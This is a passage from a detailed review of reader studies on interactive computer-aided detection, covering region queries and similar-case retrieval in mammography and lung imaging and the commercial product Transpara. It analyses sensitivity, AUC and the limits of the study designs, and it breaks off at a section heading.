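One cancerous mass in the 2010 study shows how the queries were supposed to work. Seven of the nine readers found it both with and without the software but rated it much more suspicious when they could see the software's finding. An eighth found it only with the software, and the ninth gave it a slightly lower rating.

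### Reading time

Readers took an average of 84.7 seconds per examination without the software and 85.9 seconds with it (p = 0.13). The radiologists' average rose from 70.0 to 72.8 seconds, a small but statistically significant increase (p = 0.02). Some readers' times changed much more. One radiologist went from 57.8 to 70.8 seconds, while one non-radiologist went from 84.3 to 67.7. The researchers excluded readings longer than five minutes, about 3% of the total, assuming that something had interrupted the reader.

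Queries seem to have added little reading time because readers clicked on areas they were already examining. But the radiologists were reading slowly, with individual averages of 58 to 89 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds per examination in the later Nijmegen eye-tracking study. The 2010 results therefore give little idea of how often a radiologist working at the faster pace would click, or how much each click would slow them down.

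### How well readers used the score

The researchers also applied the averaging formula from Karssemeijer's earlier work to the findings readers had reported. If the software had regions in both views, they used the more suspicious one. If it had none, they again counted its score as zero.

For the radiologists, the formula gave a mean sensitivity of 32.7%, compared with 29.3% when they used the queries themselves. At first sight, they seem to have got only about half of the available benefit, 4.4 of 7.8 percentage points.

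Using the scores well is difficult. The accuracy measure depends only on how a reader ranks the findings, so raising every rating by ten points does not change the result. To improve, the reader must raise the ratings of cancers more than those of harmless densities, and do so consistently over many cases. A reader may follow the software in one case and ignore it in the next, whereas a formula always gives the software's score the same weight.

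But most of the radiologists' shortfall came from one person. Radiologist 8's result fell from 30.2% to 25.7% with the queries, while the formula would have raised it to 37.0%. The other three averaged 23.1% unaided, 30.5% with queries and 31.3% with the formula, so the queries gave them nearly all of the formula's benefit. The researchers suggest that Radiologist 8 had too little training to know how much weight to give the software. Ordinary variation between two readings of difficult cases could also explain much of the drop.

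The comparison may also favour the formula. The paper does not say how the researchers chose the weight, and if they chose the one that worked best on these 120 examinations, the formula would probably do less well on new ones.

Averaging can reverse a correct ranking when the software misses a cancer. Suppose a reader rates a cancer 60 and a harmless density 40. The software finds no region at the cancer, which counts as 0, and scores the density 30. With equal weights, the cancer falls to 30 and the density to 35. A reader using queries could disregard the empty response if the mass looked convincing enough.

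This flexibility may partly explain why the non-radiologists did better with queries (39.2%) than with the formula (33.0%), although the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant across all nine readers. The non-radiologists may also have done better because some of them used the queries to search for cancers. The formula can only change the ranking of findings a reader has already reported, but a reader who clicks widely may find a cancer they would otherwise have missed. One non-radiologist opened 500 of the 587 available regions, which is close to seeing all the marks.

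The paper attributes the benefit entirely to better interpretation because the workstation never displayed prompts. That goes too far if readers could find regions by clicking around, though most readers probably did not find their cancers that way. *Analysis of probed regions in an interactive CAD system* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2009) recorded the clicks of ten readers on 60 cases. When readers correctly reported a mass, their first click had landed on it 74.6% of the time, and at least one of their first five clicks had landed on it 93.2% of the time. They had probably noticed many of these masses almost immediately. However, these figures cover only the masses that readers reported, and readers may have found some of those they did not click early by clicking more widely.

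### Evidence from chest X-rays

The Nijmegen group later tested the same design on chest X-rays, and the results raise more doubt about how well doctors use the scores. In *New methods for using computer-aided detection information*, Schalekamp, van Ginneken and colleagues (2014) asked six radiologists and six residents to read 300 chest X-rays, 111 of which showed a lung nodule. The software's marks and scores stayed hidden until the reader clicked on a location. Querying regions this way raised the AUC from 0.824 to 0.834, which could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Combining the scores by formula also gave 0.834, but that improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.006), presumably because the formula helped more consistently across readers and cases.

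The difference was clearer at false-positive rates below 20%. Mean sensitivity in that range was 64% both without the software and with queries, and 68.5% with the formula (calculated by dividing the reported partial areas by the width of the range). The software's scores therefore contained useful information, but on average readers did not perform better in this range when they used the scores themselves.

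Non-radiologists again had better results. Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues (2011), in *Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant in chest radiography*, had six of them read 223 chest X-rays. They did significantly better with region queries than with prompts at low false-positive rates. Perhaps people with less experience benefit more from a second opinion, or accept one more readily. In either case, their results are not a good way to estimate how much radiologists would benefit.

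The developers of the mammography workstation expected readers to use the scores better as they learned the software's strengths and weaknesses, but practice alone may not be enough. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012), six readers worked through 140 chest X-rays in four groups of 35 and received individual feedback after each group. They became no better at telling the software's correct marks from its false ones, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Short-term feedback fails to increase chest CAD effectiveness*. The study showed marks after an unaided reading rather than in response to region queries, and months of daily use might teach more than four rounds of feedback. Still, it gives little reason to assume that a short course would have fixed the problem.

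### How far the 2010 result applies

A third of the examinations contained cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in screening, and radiologists had already missed every one of these cancers. The researchers chose these cases to make any effect of the software easier to detect. In ordinary screening, many cancers are obvious enough for radiologists to recall without help, so the average improvement would probably be smaller. Readers also knew their decisions would not affect any patient, which may have changed how readily they reported a finding.

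The images were scans of film mammograms. Readers viewed them on a single 4-megapixel colour screen, although radiologists commonly used two 5-megapixel greyscale monitors. Only 25 of the 120 examinations included the craniocaudal view. The researchers argue that these conditions could not have affected the difference between reading with and without the software, because they were the same in both cases. Keeping the conditions the same avoids biasing the comparison, but the size of the benefit could still depend on them. For example, a software score may add less when the reader also has a second view to help judge a density.

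The study also left out cancers visible only as calcifications, so its results support region queries only for masses. Calcifications are tiny and easy to overlook, so a design that responds only to clicks might do worse than prompts at helping readers find them. A clinic that adopted region queries might still want automatic marks for calcifications.

The study's most important gap is that no one read with prompts. The researchers note that an earlier experiment with a similar design and cases found no significant improvement from prompts among readers with little training. But a significant improvement in one study and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the interactive method is better than prompts.

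Unlike ordinary prompting, the workstation both hid the marks and added a suspicion score, so the improvement in 2010 might have come from the scores alone. Software can show scores without hiding the marks. In CADET II, a large British trial of CAD, more suspicious regions had larger prompts, and the Nijmegen researchers suggest that this information may have contributed to the trial's good results. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*, by Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, later tested region queries directly against prompts.

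## The 2013 comparison of region queries with prompts

Hupse and colleagues had the same readers use prompts and region queries on the same mammograms. On average, prompts left the readers' accuracy unchanged, while region queries improved it. However, only the queries came with suspicion scores, so it is unclear, as in the 2010 study, whether hiding the marks helped.

### Two readings of 200 examinations

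Nine certified screening radiologists and three residents trained in breast imaging read 200 digital examinations. Eighty contained cancer, of which screening had found 63 and missed 17. The 120 without cancer included 20 false positives, in which screening radiologists had recalled a woman for something harmless.

The software was the Nijmegen group's own program for detecting masses and distorted tissue. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that the researchers had trained it on 11,793 scanned film mammograms, which contained 1,853 malignant regions.

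Each reader read the set twice. In the prompt session, the reader recorded and rated findings without help, then switched on the prompts and recorded the findings again. The first ratings also served as the unaided result. In the query session, the software's regions and scores stayed hidden until the reader clicked on them, as on the 2010 workstation.

The prompts therefore came after an unaided reading, as in early commercial CAD. The study did not test concurrent display, although AuntMinnieEurope's description of the prompts as marks displayed "while the radiologist reads a study" suggests it did. The study's results cannot show whether region queries are better than marks that are visible from the start.

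### Which comparison was significant

The main measure was the partial area under the LROC curve for false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. The reported values were 0.57 without help and 0.62 with queries. An unscaled area over that range could not exceed 0.2, so these must be mean sensitivities of 57% and 62%. The five-point gain is equivalent to an average reader finding four more of the 80 cancers.

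The P value of 0.009 is for the comparison of queries with unaided reading. The study's abstract reports no direct test of queries against prompts. HealthDay's *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013) opens with the claim that queries improve detection compared with prompts, but the only significant difference it reports is from unaided reading. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, cite the study as evidence of a significant improvement over both unaided reading and traditional CAD, but give no P value for either.

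How much the direct test matters depends on how individual readers responded to the prompts. For each reader,

queries − prompts = (queries − unaided) − (prompts − unaided).

If prompts barely changed anyone's result, the last term is close to zero for every reader, and a direct test would give nearly the same answer as the reported one. Such a small effect seems likely, because readers were revising ratings they had only just made. But if prompts helped some readers and harmed others by similar amounts, the average would also barely change, and a direct test could give a quite different answer.

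The abstract gives only averages across radiologists and residents combined. If the three residents had each gained 10 points, the nine radiologists would have needed to gain only 3.3 points on average for the overall average gain to be five. In the 2010 study, the less qualified readers gained much more than the radiologists.

### Whether the unaided result is a fair baseline

Researchers can measure unaided performance in a separate session or just before they switch the software on. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* calls the first method the most valid and the second quicker and cheaper but open to bias. Hupse and colleagues used the second method. Readers who know prompts are coming may search less carefully or put less thought into ratings they can still change. Their unaided results would then be too low, making queries look more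 helpful than they are.

There are two reasons to think this bias was small. Readers who had held back at first should have improved when they went over the images again with prompts, but on average they did not. The readers also seem to have taken their time. *Standalone computer-aided detection compared to radiologists' performance*, a 2012 companion study, covers apparently the same readings, in which nine radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations without CAD. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD could work as second reader, Dutch researchers say* (2012) reports that these readers spent an average of 44 seconds on each examination. The researchers saw no sign that the readers were less vigilant than in ordinary screening.

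### What else differed between the two sessions

| | Prompt session | Query session |
|---|---|---|
| When the software's findings appeared | After the reader had recorded an unaided judgement | While the reader was still forming a judgement |
| Which findings appeared | All those above the display threshold | Only those the reader clicked on |
| Suspicion scores | Not shown | Shown |
| Cancers for which the software had a region to show | Probably 67 of 80 | Probably 73 of 80 |

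The figures in the last row, 84% with prompts and 91% with queries, are much more likely to be the software's sensitivities at two display thresholds than the readers' own, which is how AuntMinnieEurope presents them. The twelve readers made 960 readings of cancers, so their combined sensitivity would not naturally be expressed as a count out of 80. In the companion study, the radiologists detected only 73.6% of the cancers unaided at a false-positive rate of 20%. Prompts did not improve performance at false-positive rates up to 20%, so an average sensitivity of 84% with prompts would imply far more false alarms, or a count that included findings the readers had rated as barely suspicious.

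A lower threshold for queries would also match the group's practice in 2010, and Du-Crow and colleagues note that query systems can run at a higher sensitivity.

If this interpretation is right, six cancers had a region in the query session but no prompt in the other session, which could explain some of the improvement. Suppose readers found 57% of these six unaided, their average for all cancers, and 100% with queries. Mean sensitivity would then rise by 6 × 0.43 / 80, or 3.2 percentage points. This upper limit would be higher if the six were harder to detect than average. But the software had scored all six below the threshold for prompts, so a reader who clicked on one would have seen a relatively low score. Such a score would rarely be a strong reason to recall a woman, so the real contribution was probably much smaller.

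The timing could matter too. In the prompt session, readers had already committed to a rating and, like Kunar's students, may have been reluctant to change it. With queries, readers could consider the software's finding before they settled on a rating.

### Were the scores responsible?

The researchers say results were better with queries because the queries helped readers avoid decision errors and because most radiologists clicked on only a few regions, so they saw fewer false marks.

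Fewer false marks alone cannot explain why readers did better than they did without help, because unaided readers see no false marks. The software must have given them useful information. Hiding the marks may still have made readers more receptive to that information, if frequent false prompts lead them to ignore correct ones.

The researchers' other reason, better judgement, depends heavily on the score. Without a score, a click would show only that the software had found a region there, as a prompt does. The prompts in this study were plain outlines, so a region just above the threshold looked the same as one the software rated highly suspicious, but readers using queries could see the difference. The researchers write that the scores usually agreed with the readers' interpretations, and when they did not, "readers were alerted and paid more attention".

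The scores were good enough to be worth consulting. The companion study compared the software working alone with the unaided radiologists:

| False-positive rate | Cancers found by the software | Cancers found by the radiologists | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.7% | 51.8% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 62.0% | 73.6% | < 0.001 |

The software performed about as well as the residents at every false-positive rate. It did so without using earlier mammograms, which the readers had for 190 of the 200 examinations.

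The choice of cases may have made the scores look more useful than they would be in a clinic. The software did better than the radiologists on the 17 cancers that screening had missed and the 20 women recalled unnecessarily, which together made up 18.5% of the set. In the Dutch programme's 2024 figures, unnecessary recalls and cancers diagnosed after a negative result together account for about 2% of the women screened. Readers in ordinary screening would therefore have far fewer mistakes for the scores to correct.

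### Evidence from other experiments

Scores can help even when the marks are visible. Du-Crow and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which non-experts looked for clusters of dots of a particular colour. All marks were visible in both conditions, and participants found more clusters when each mark's colour showed how likely it was to be correct than when it did not.

Radiology offers weaker evidence of the same kind. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, commercial CAD varied the size of its prompts to indicate how suspicious a region was. Readers were more likely to recall women with cancer when the mass prompts were larger (p = 0.02), but they were also more likely to recall women without cancer when the prompts were larger (p = 0.02). A visible score can therefore add false alarms as well as detections. The pattern does not prove that size influenced the readers, because they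 might have found the same regions more suspicious without any prompt.

Other experiments suggest that hiding the findings is itself beneficial. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes in images loosely modelled on mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, students who could see the software's marks from the start were much less likely to find a target that the software had missed, especially when only 10% of the images contained one. The researchers then gave 31 new students a version that revealed the software's finding only after they had selected a region, and the software's misses no longer affected their performance.

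This version produced a small but significant benefit when 10% of the images contained a target, and none when half of them did. If radiologists behave the same way, hiding the findings might help more in screening than in the Nijmegen study, where 40% of the examinations contained cancer. However, the students searched for letters, and the researchers tested visible and hidden findings on different groups of people.

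Du-Crow and colleagues tested region queries on about 40 non-experts, who searched artificial images for real clusters of calcifications. The software had a region at 90% of the clusters and an average of two false regions per image. Clicking a region revealed its score, from 1 to 100. Queries did not significantly change sensitivity (67.3% without them, 65.7% with them) or the number of false alarms.

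The scores in this experiment could not help participants distinguish clusters from false regions, because the researchers gave false regions random scores from the same distribution as the true ones. Participants still followed high scores more often than low ones. The experiment therefore tested hidden marks without useful scores. The lack of improvement looks like a failure to reproduce the Nijmegen result, but it would be expected if the Nijmegen readers had benefited mainly from the scores. It could also be because the participants had no medical training, or because they clicked on fewer than half of the clusters that had a region.

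The results also complicate the argument that queries protect readers from false marks. Participants saw a median of 10 or 11 false regions in 100 images, compared with 48 in the group's previous experiment, which displayed prompts automatically. But they accepted 68% of those they saw, compared with 14% in the earlier experiment. If both percentages refer to the false regions that people looked at, participants accepted about seven in each experiment. People may be more likely to believe a mark when it confirms a suspicion they already had.

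Queries had another effect that could have offset this. Participants clicked about 100 times on places where the software had no region, and then reported a cluster at only about 3% of them. Du-Crow and colleagues suggest that people took the lack of a response as reassurance, which would prevent false alarms whenever the software was right.

### How to separate hiding from scoring

Separating the two effects would require testing four versions of the software, and Hupse and colleagues tested only the first and last. The invented results below show why those two are not enough. Each column is consistent with an increase from 57% to 62%.

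| Version | If scores matter most | If hiding matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without scores | 57% | 57% |
| Prompts with scores | 61% | 58% |
| Queries without scores | 58% | 61% |
| Queries with scores | 62% | 62% |

In the first column, scores add four points whether or not the marks are hidden, and hiding the marks adds one. In the second column, the sizes of the two effects are swapped. If the first column were correct, a clinic could get most of the benefit by adding scores to ordinary prompts.

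All four versions would have to use the same display threshold and provide help at the same stage. For example, readers could always record an unaided judgement first, then either see all the marks or begin clicking. A separate session without software would provide the baseline. To keep readers from remembering images, the researchers could divide the examinations into groups and rotate the groups among readers, so that no one read the same examination twice but every examination appeared in every version.

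For a quicker check, the researchers could use the original data and average the software's scores with the ratings readers gave before they switched on the prompts, as the Nijmegen group had done in earlier experiments. If the result reached 62%, the information in the scores would be enough to explain the whole improvement. Hiding the marks might still have helped readers use that information.

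### Attempts to repeat the result

No one seems to have directly replicated the comparison by having radiologists use both region queries and traditional prompts on mammograms. An independent replication would be valuable because the method's developers ran the original study, and several of its authors disclosed financial ties to the medical technology industry, as HealthDay notes.

The closest repetitions are the same group's chest X-ray studies, which had mixed results. Queries helped non-radiologists in the 2011 study but did not significantly improve the results of radiologists and residents in the 2014 study by Schalekamp and colleagues. In mammography, the closest later comparison is from 2026 and uses a modern AI system.

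## Queries that retrieve similar past cases in mammography and lung CT

Bin Zheng and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh built a system in which a reader's query starts a new analysis, whereas a click in the Nijmegen experiments could reveal only what the software had computed before the reader opened the examination. The software examines the place the reader has chosen, retrieves similar regions from past patients and shows them with their known outcomes. The reader gets an answer even where the software had found nothing suspicious, and can see some of the evidence behind the score. Researchers call this content-based image retrieval because the software searches by what the images show rather than by the words in their reports.

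### How the software finds similar masses

*Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Mammography Using Content-Based Image Retrieval Approaches* (Zheng, 2009) describes the steps of a query. The software expands a region outwards from the point the reader queries to the edge of the suspected mass and draws the mass's outline. It then measures features such as the mass's size, how round it is and how spiky its margin is, and compares these measurements with a library of reference regions. Some of these regions are cancers, and the others are benign masses or normal tissue that CAD had wrongly marked.

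A nearest-neighbour method treats the features as coordinates and picks the references closest to the queried mass:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the features)

An invented example uses only two features, size and contrast, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The queried mass has a size of 0.8 and a contrast of 0.9, and the software searches five references for the three nearest.

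| Reference | Size | Contrast | Outcome | Distance | Weight (1 / distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.9 | Benign | 0.1 | 10 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | Cancer | 0.2 | 5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | Cancer | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | Benign | 0.5 | Not used |
| E | 0.2 | 0.1 | Cancer | 1.0 | Not used |

The score is the cancers' share of the total weight: (5 + 2.5) / (10 + 5 + 2.5) = 0.43. Two of the three references are cancers, but the score is below one half because the closest match is benign. A reader who relied on the score could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who counted the cancers.

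*Interactive Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Breast Masses* (Zheng, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2007) describes a system that measured 14 features of a queried mass and searched 3,000 references. It selected the 25 with the closest features, compared their brightness patterns with that of the queried mass, and displayed the best six matches. The developers wanted matches that also looked right to a person, because readers are likely to ignore references they find unconvincing. Measuring the features is difficult. When the software and a human observer each sorted the 3,000 references into three grades of spikiness, they agreed on only 58.8%.

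A nearest-neighbour search always returns the same number of references, however poor the match. In the example, doubling the three distances would halve the weights but leave the score at 0.43. Zheng's review reports a test of this weakness on 3,000 regions, in which the AUC was 0.854 when the software answered every query and 0.932 when it answered only those whose best match had a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. Masses with close matches may be easier to classify, but Zheng recommends that the software show how close the match is.

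Accuracy also depends on the number and choice of references. In another experiment in the review, the AUC rose from 0.715 with 630 references to 0.874 with 1,591, then levelled off. Removing 174 references that performed poorly from the full library of 3,153 raised the AUC to 0.914. But retrieval may be less accurate than a program that learns one general rule from all its training images. When researchers tested both approaches on the same images, at 0.3 false marks per image, the general program detected 75.8% of masses and the retrieval program detected 65.9%.

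### The Pittsburgh pilot

Zheng, Abrams and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluation of an interactive computer-aided diagnosis (ICAD) system for mammography*, tested the idea with five radiologists, who read 32 examinations. Of these, 12 showed a subtle cancer, 12 showed a subtle benign mass and 8 were negative. The radiologists read each examination in three successive modes. In the first, they worked unaided, marking suspicious regions and giving each one separate ratings for detection and malignancy. In the second, the software displayed its prompts. In the third, they had to query at least one region, and the software showed the six most similar references along with its scores. They could revise their ratings in the second and third modes.

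| Mode | Regions marked, all readers | Regions added | Regions with changed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 271 | – | – |
| Prompts | 276 | 5 | 0 |
| Compulsory query | 281 | 5 | 28 |

The prompts led the radiologists to add five regions but not to change any earlier ratings. After the queries, they changed their ratings of 28 regions, about a tenth of those they had marked unaided. They also queried 18 additional regions, then marked five of them and discarded 13.

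These results are weak evidence that similar cases persuade radiologists but prompts do not, because prompts add little on regions that the reader has already marked. The queries were also compulsory, and having to return to a region may make a reader reconsider it regardless of what the software shows. A third look without software would have shown how many ratings change anyway. The references and scores appeared together, so either could have caused the changes.

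The changes did not measurably improve accuracy. Individual AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.71 for detecting masses and from 0.50 to 0.73 for classifying them, and the differences between modes were not significant (p = 0.67 and p = 0.43). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system could increase radiologists' confidence, but this would help patients only if the confidence were justified.

They also warn that the order of the modes may have hidden a benefit. Radiologists accept more false positives in a laboratory than in a clinic, and in this study they marked an average of 54 regions each in 32 examinations. They were often reluctant to change those decisions later. Reading in sequence is quick and simple, but it tests whether help can change a decision already made. In a clinic, a radiologist could consult the references before deciding.

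### References without scores

*Usefulness of presentation of similar images in the diagnosis of breast masses* (Muramatsu, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) tested similar images without the scores, so the experiment isolates the effect of the images. Ten readers in the United States and eleven in Japan rated 100 masses, half of them malignant, on cropped images. After each rating, the screen automatically showed the four most similar benign masses and the four most similar malignant ones from a library of 909, and the reader could revise the rating. Readers could also request four more of each kind. Because every display contained equal numbers of benign and malignant masses, readers could not rely on counting the cancers and had to decide which group the mass resembled more.

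The mean AUC rose from 0.915 to 0.924 in the American group (p = 0.047) and from 0.913 to 0.925 in the Japanese group (p = 0.13). Readers in both groups were willing to revise ratings they had recorded only moments earlier. The American readers made substantial changes in the right direction for an average of 13 masses and in the wrong direction for 8. For the Japanese readers, the averages were 16 and 7.

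Less experienced readers again gained more. *Presentation of similar images for diagnosis of breast masses on mammograms* (Muramatsu, Schmidt and colleagues, 2009) reports that the five American residents improved from 0.880 to 0.896. The individual results imply that the other five Americans, who specialised in breast imaging, improved only from 0.950 to 0.953.

The new study's conditions favoured the software. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the average AUC had hardly changed, and the researchers found that atypical references confused readers. For the new study, they removed difficult-to-classify masses from the library and excluded the most difficult ones, for which radiologists most need a second opinion, from the test set.

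### Naming diffuse lung diseases on CT

Researchers have also tested retrieval on CT scans of diffuse lung diseases, in which inflammation or scarring affects large parts of the lungs. Radiologists can usually see that something is wrong, but many diseases produce similar patterns, so these studies test whether retrieval helps radiologists interpret what they see. They provide little evidence about overlooked lesions.

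Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, had eight radiologists in Vienna read scans from a set of 108 covering 22 diagnoses. Four were residents and four were fully trained but did not specialise in lungs. To make a query, the reader drew a box around part of the lung. A neural network converted the contents into coordinates, much as in the example above, but it had learned for itself what to measure. The software then displayed the three most likely of 19 visual patterns, similar cases from a database of 6,542 scans, and possible diagnoses with links to reference articles.

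Each radiologist read 27 scans without retrieval and, 9 to 15 months later, 27 different scans with the option to use it. No radiologist read the same scan twice, so none had an earlier answer to stick to. The radiologists could use books and the internet in both phases.

| Readings | Correct without retrieval | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Reader looked something up | 34.7% of 95 | 42.2% of 154 |
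| Reader looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 | 58.3% of 60 |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

The study's abstract gives the first row as the overall accuracy (p = 0.083), but accuracy over all readings rose by less than two percentage points. Readers looked things up in 72% of readings when they had retrieval, compared with 44% when they did not, so accuracy could improve in both rows while barely changing overall. If the additional searches were for moderately difficult scans that readers would otherwise have diagnosed from memory, those scans would have moved from the second row to the first. They would be easier than the scans already in the first row and harder than those left in the second, so the move would raise both averages even if no scan was diagnosed more accurately.

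The time saving is more convincing, though smaller than the reported 31.3%. That figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for whether readers looked anything up, but retrieval itself changed how often they did. The unadjusted average time fell 20%, from 279 to 222 seconds. Some of that drop may reflect another year's experience, since every reader used retrieval in the second phase. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that developed the software.

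Other studies tested a Siemens product. According to *AI co-pilot* (2023), it sends the image slice and the region the reader has drawn to a cloud service, which converts them into a numerical "fingerprint" for the search. Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021) tested it with three medical students and three residents on 50 scans in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*. The students' accuracy rose from 30.0% to 85.3% with the product, and the residents' from 60.7% to 93.3%.

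The cases and tools given to readers probably explain much of the difference from the Vienna study. Pogarell and colleagues chose only diseases that were in the software's database. With retrieval, readers also had a built-in textbook and could filter the results by clinical details such as smoking. Without it, they could only guess when they did not recognise a disease. An answer counted as correct if any of up to three suggested diagnoses was right. The study shows that the software as a whole helps inexperienced readers, but not how much the similar images contribute.

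*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) let two residents consult other sources throughout and found a much smaller change. Each resident read 14 scans without retrieval and, six weeks later, read the same scans with compulsory retrieval. Their combined correct diagnoses rose from 10 of 28 (35.7%) to 13 of 28 (46.4%), and all of the improvement came from one resident. The abstract's higher figure of 53.6% with retrieval comes from different scans, for which retrieval was optional.

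Total time per scan did not change significantly, but the residents spent 54 seconds examining the scan itself, down from 104, and 81 seconds consulting the software and other sources, up from 31. They had seen the scans before, which would have shortened the second reading. Still, similar cases may take attention away from the patient's own images, even though they appear only when the reader asks for them.

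Two other studies differ more from the Pittsburgh design. AuntMinnie's *Image search engine boosts chest CT diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Choe and colleagues in which retrieval improved the diagnosis of diffuse lung disease, but the software matched whole scans, so readers did not choose a region to search with. For single lung nodules, Röhrich and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which retrieval improved accuracy by 13%.

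### How each kind of answer can mislead

When software gives a cancer a low score, the reader can check that conclusion only against the mammogram. Retrieval shows past cases and leaves the conclusion to the reader, who can disregard the cases if they look nothing like the queried region. This matters because poor matches are common. In the study by Böttcher and colleagues, the first retrieved case shared no CT pattern with the reader's region in 16 of 61 uses.

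Good matches can mislead a reader more than poor ones when a cancer looks benign. A search that works as intended may retrieve similar-looking benign masses and confirm the reader's mistake. Muramatsu and colleagues concluded from their first experiment that similar images would not help with such masses and would only reinforce a wrong first judgement. They add that a misleading score could do the same.

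However, retrieval may be more prone to this problem, because a program that better reproduces radiologists' sense of similarity is likely to share more of their mistakes. Muramatsu's software was trained on radiologists' similarity ratings, and the Pittsburgh developers also tried to find matches that people would accept.

The same references can also lead readers to different conclusions. For some benign masses, the American readers became more suspicious after seeing the references, while the Japanese readers became more confident that the mass was harmless. Muramatsu and colleagues suggest that the risk of lawsuits may make American radiologists especially afraid of missing a cancer. They also observed that the Americans relied mainly on the margin of a mass, whereas the Japanese readers also considered its density.

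Finally, the designs differ in what they show when the software has nothing useful to offer. The Nijmegen workstation displayed nothing, which a reader could wrongly take to mean that the region was normal. A retrieval program displays its nearest matches even if none is close. The Siemens software does not consider normal scans, so a query on healthy lung presumably brings up diseased ones. Programs that classify a region can also return a result without a sound basis. *No sonographer, no radiologist* describes S-Detect, a breast ultrasound program that analyses a mass the user points to and always returns "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant", regardless of image quality. If a retrieval program reported how close its matches were, as Zheng proposed, it could warn the reader when its library contained nothing similar, in which case the search would not indicate whether the region was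 normal.

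## Transpara: region queries combined with automatic marks

Region queries became commercially available in Transpara, a program that also marks suspicious regions automatically and rates the whole examination. Karssemeijer founded its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, as a spin-off from the university hospital in Nijmegen. The company was incorporated in 2014, according to Radboudumc's *About Screenpoint Medical*. Early versions let readers click on a region to see its score, but ScreenPoint's descriptions of later versions no longer mention this.

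### Three kinds of output in version 1.3

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 1.3 in November 2018. ScreenPoint's summary of its application, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces online, describes three functions:

| Output | What the reader sees | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Examination-level category | A number from 1 to 10, always on screen | Deciding how much attention the examination needs |
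| Marks | The regions the software finds most suspicious | Noticing overlooked lesions |
| Region query | A score from 1 to 100 for the clicked region, or a small cross if the software has detected nothing there | Judging a finding the reader has already noticed |

The marks were automatic in that the software, rather than the reader's click, determined which regions they covered. However, the summary lists "activation" of the marks as a function, which suggests that readers could choose when to switch them on.

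ScreenPoint set a much stricter threshold for marking soft-tissue lesions (masses, distortions and asymmetries) than for calcifications. The software placed about 0.02 false marks per image for soft-tissue lesions and 0.2 for calcifications, or about 80 and 800 per 1,000 four-image examinations. A decade earlier, Gilbert's readers saw about 1,500 false marks for masses and 1,000 for calcifications per 1,000 examinations. The reduction was therefore almost entirely in marks for masses, which radiologists had valued least.

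The strict threshold left many soft-tissue cancers unmarked. In ScreenPoint's own tests, at slightly higher false-mark rates, the marks covered 94.1% of malignant calcifications but only 72.0% of malignant soft-tissue lesions. Region queries could help with some of the other 28%, if the reader noticed the lesion and the software had detected it at a lower level of suspicion. It makes sense to rely more on automatic marks for calcifications and more on queries for masses, because calcifications are easier to overlook.

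A successful query also showed the matching region in the other view of the same breast, if the software had found one. The small cross confirmed that the click had registered, unlike the 2010 workstation's empty response, but readers could still take the cross as reassurance.

ScreenPoint calibrated the examination-level category so that each of the ten levels contained about a tenth of screening examinations. In its tests, 78% of the cancers found at screening were in category 10. At the Dutch detection rate of about seven cancers per 1,000 women, five or six of the seven would be among the 100 examinations in category 10, so about one in 18 of those examinations would contain a cancer. The other 900 examinations would include one or two cancers. The test used cancers that screening had already found, so it provides little evidence about the cancers that radiologists miss.

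Because the category was always visible, readers had an expectation about the examination before their first query. A high category with no visible mark would also give them a reason to click around until they found the region responsible. They could then use queries as a search tool, as some of the non-radiologists apparently did in 2010.

### The 2019 reader study

Rodríguez-Ruiz, Krupinski and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of breast cancer with mammography*, tested Transpara 1.3 with 14 American radiologists, 11 of them breast specialists. Of the 240 examinations, which came from one American and one European centre, 100 showed cancer, 40 had led to unnecessary recalls and 100 were normal. Each radiologist read every examination once with Transpara and once without, at least four weeks apart. Both sessions mixed aided and unaided readings, as in the 2010 study.

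| Measurement | Without Transpara | With Transpara | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.002 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 86% | 0.046 |
| Specificity | 77% | 79% | 0.06 |
| Reading time per examination | 146 s | 149 s | 0.15 |

With Transpara, the average radiologist found three more of the 100 cancers and correctly cleared three more of the 140 women without cancer. The AUC rose for 12 of the 14 radiologists and stayed about the same for the other two. Transpara alone had an AUC of 0.89, similar to the radiologists' average. Its algorithms have changed considerably since then, so the size of the improvement is mainly of historical interest.

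Radiologists' decisions on individual examinations sometimes improved with the software and sometimes worsened. Four of the 14 radiologists recalled one woman with an invasive cancer when they read unaided, and 11 recalled her when they used Transpara. For one woman without cancer, recalls fell from 12 to 7 with the software, but for another they rose from 1 to 5. On each of 32 examinations, at least three radiologists changed their decision. More radiologists were right with the software on 23 of these examinations, and fewer were right on the other nine.

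### Why the study cannot isolate region queries

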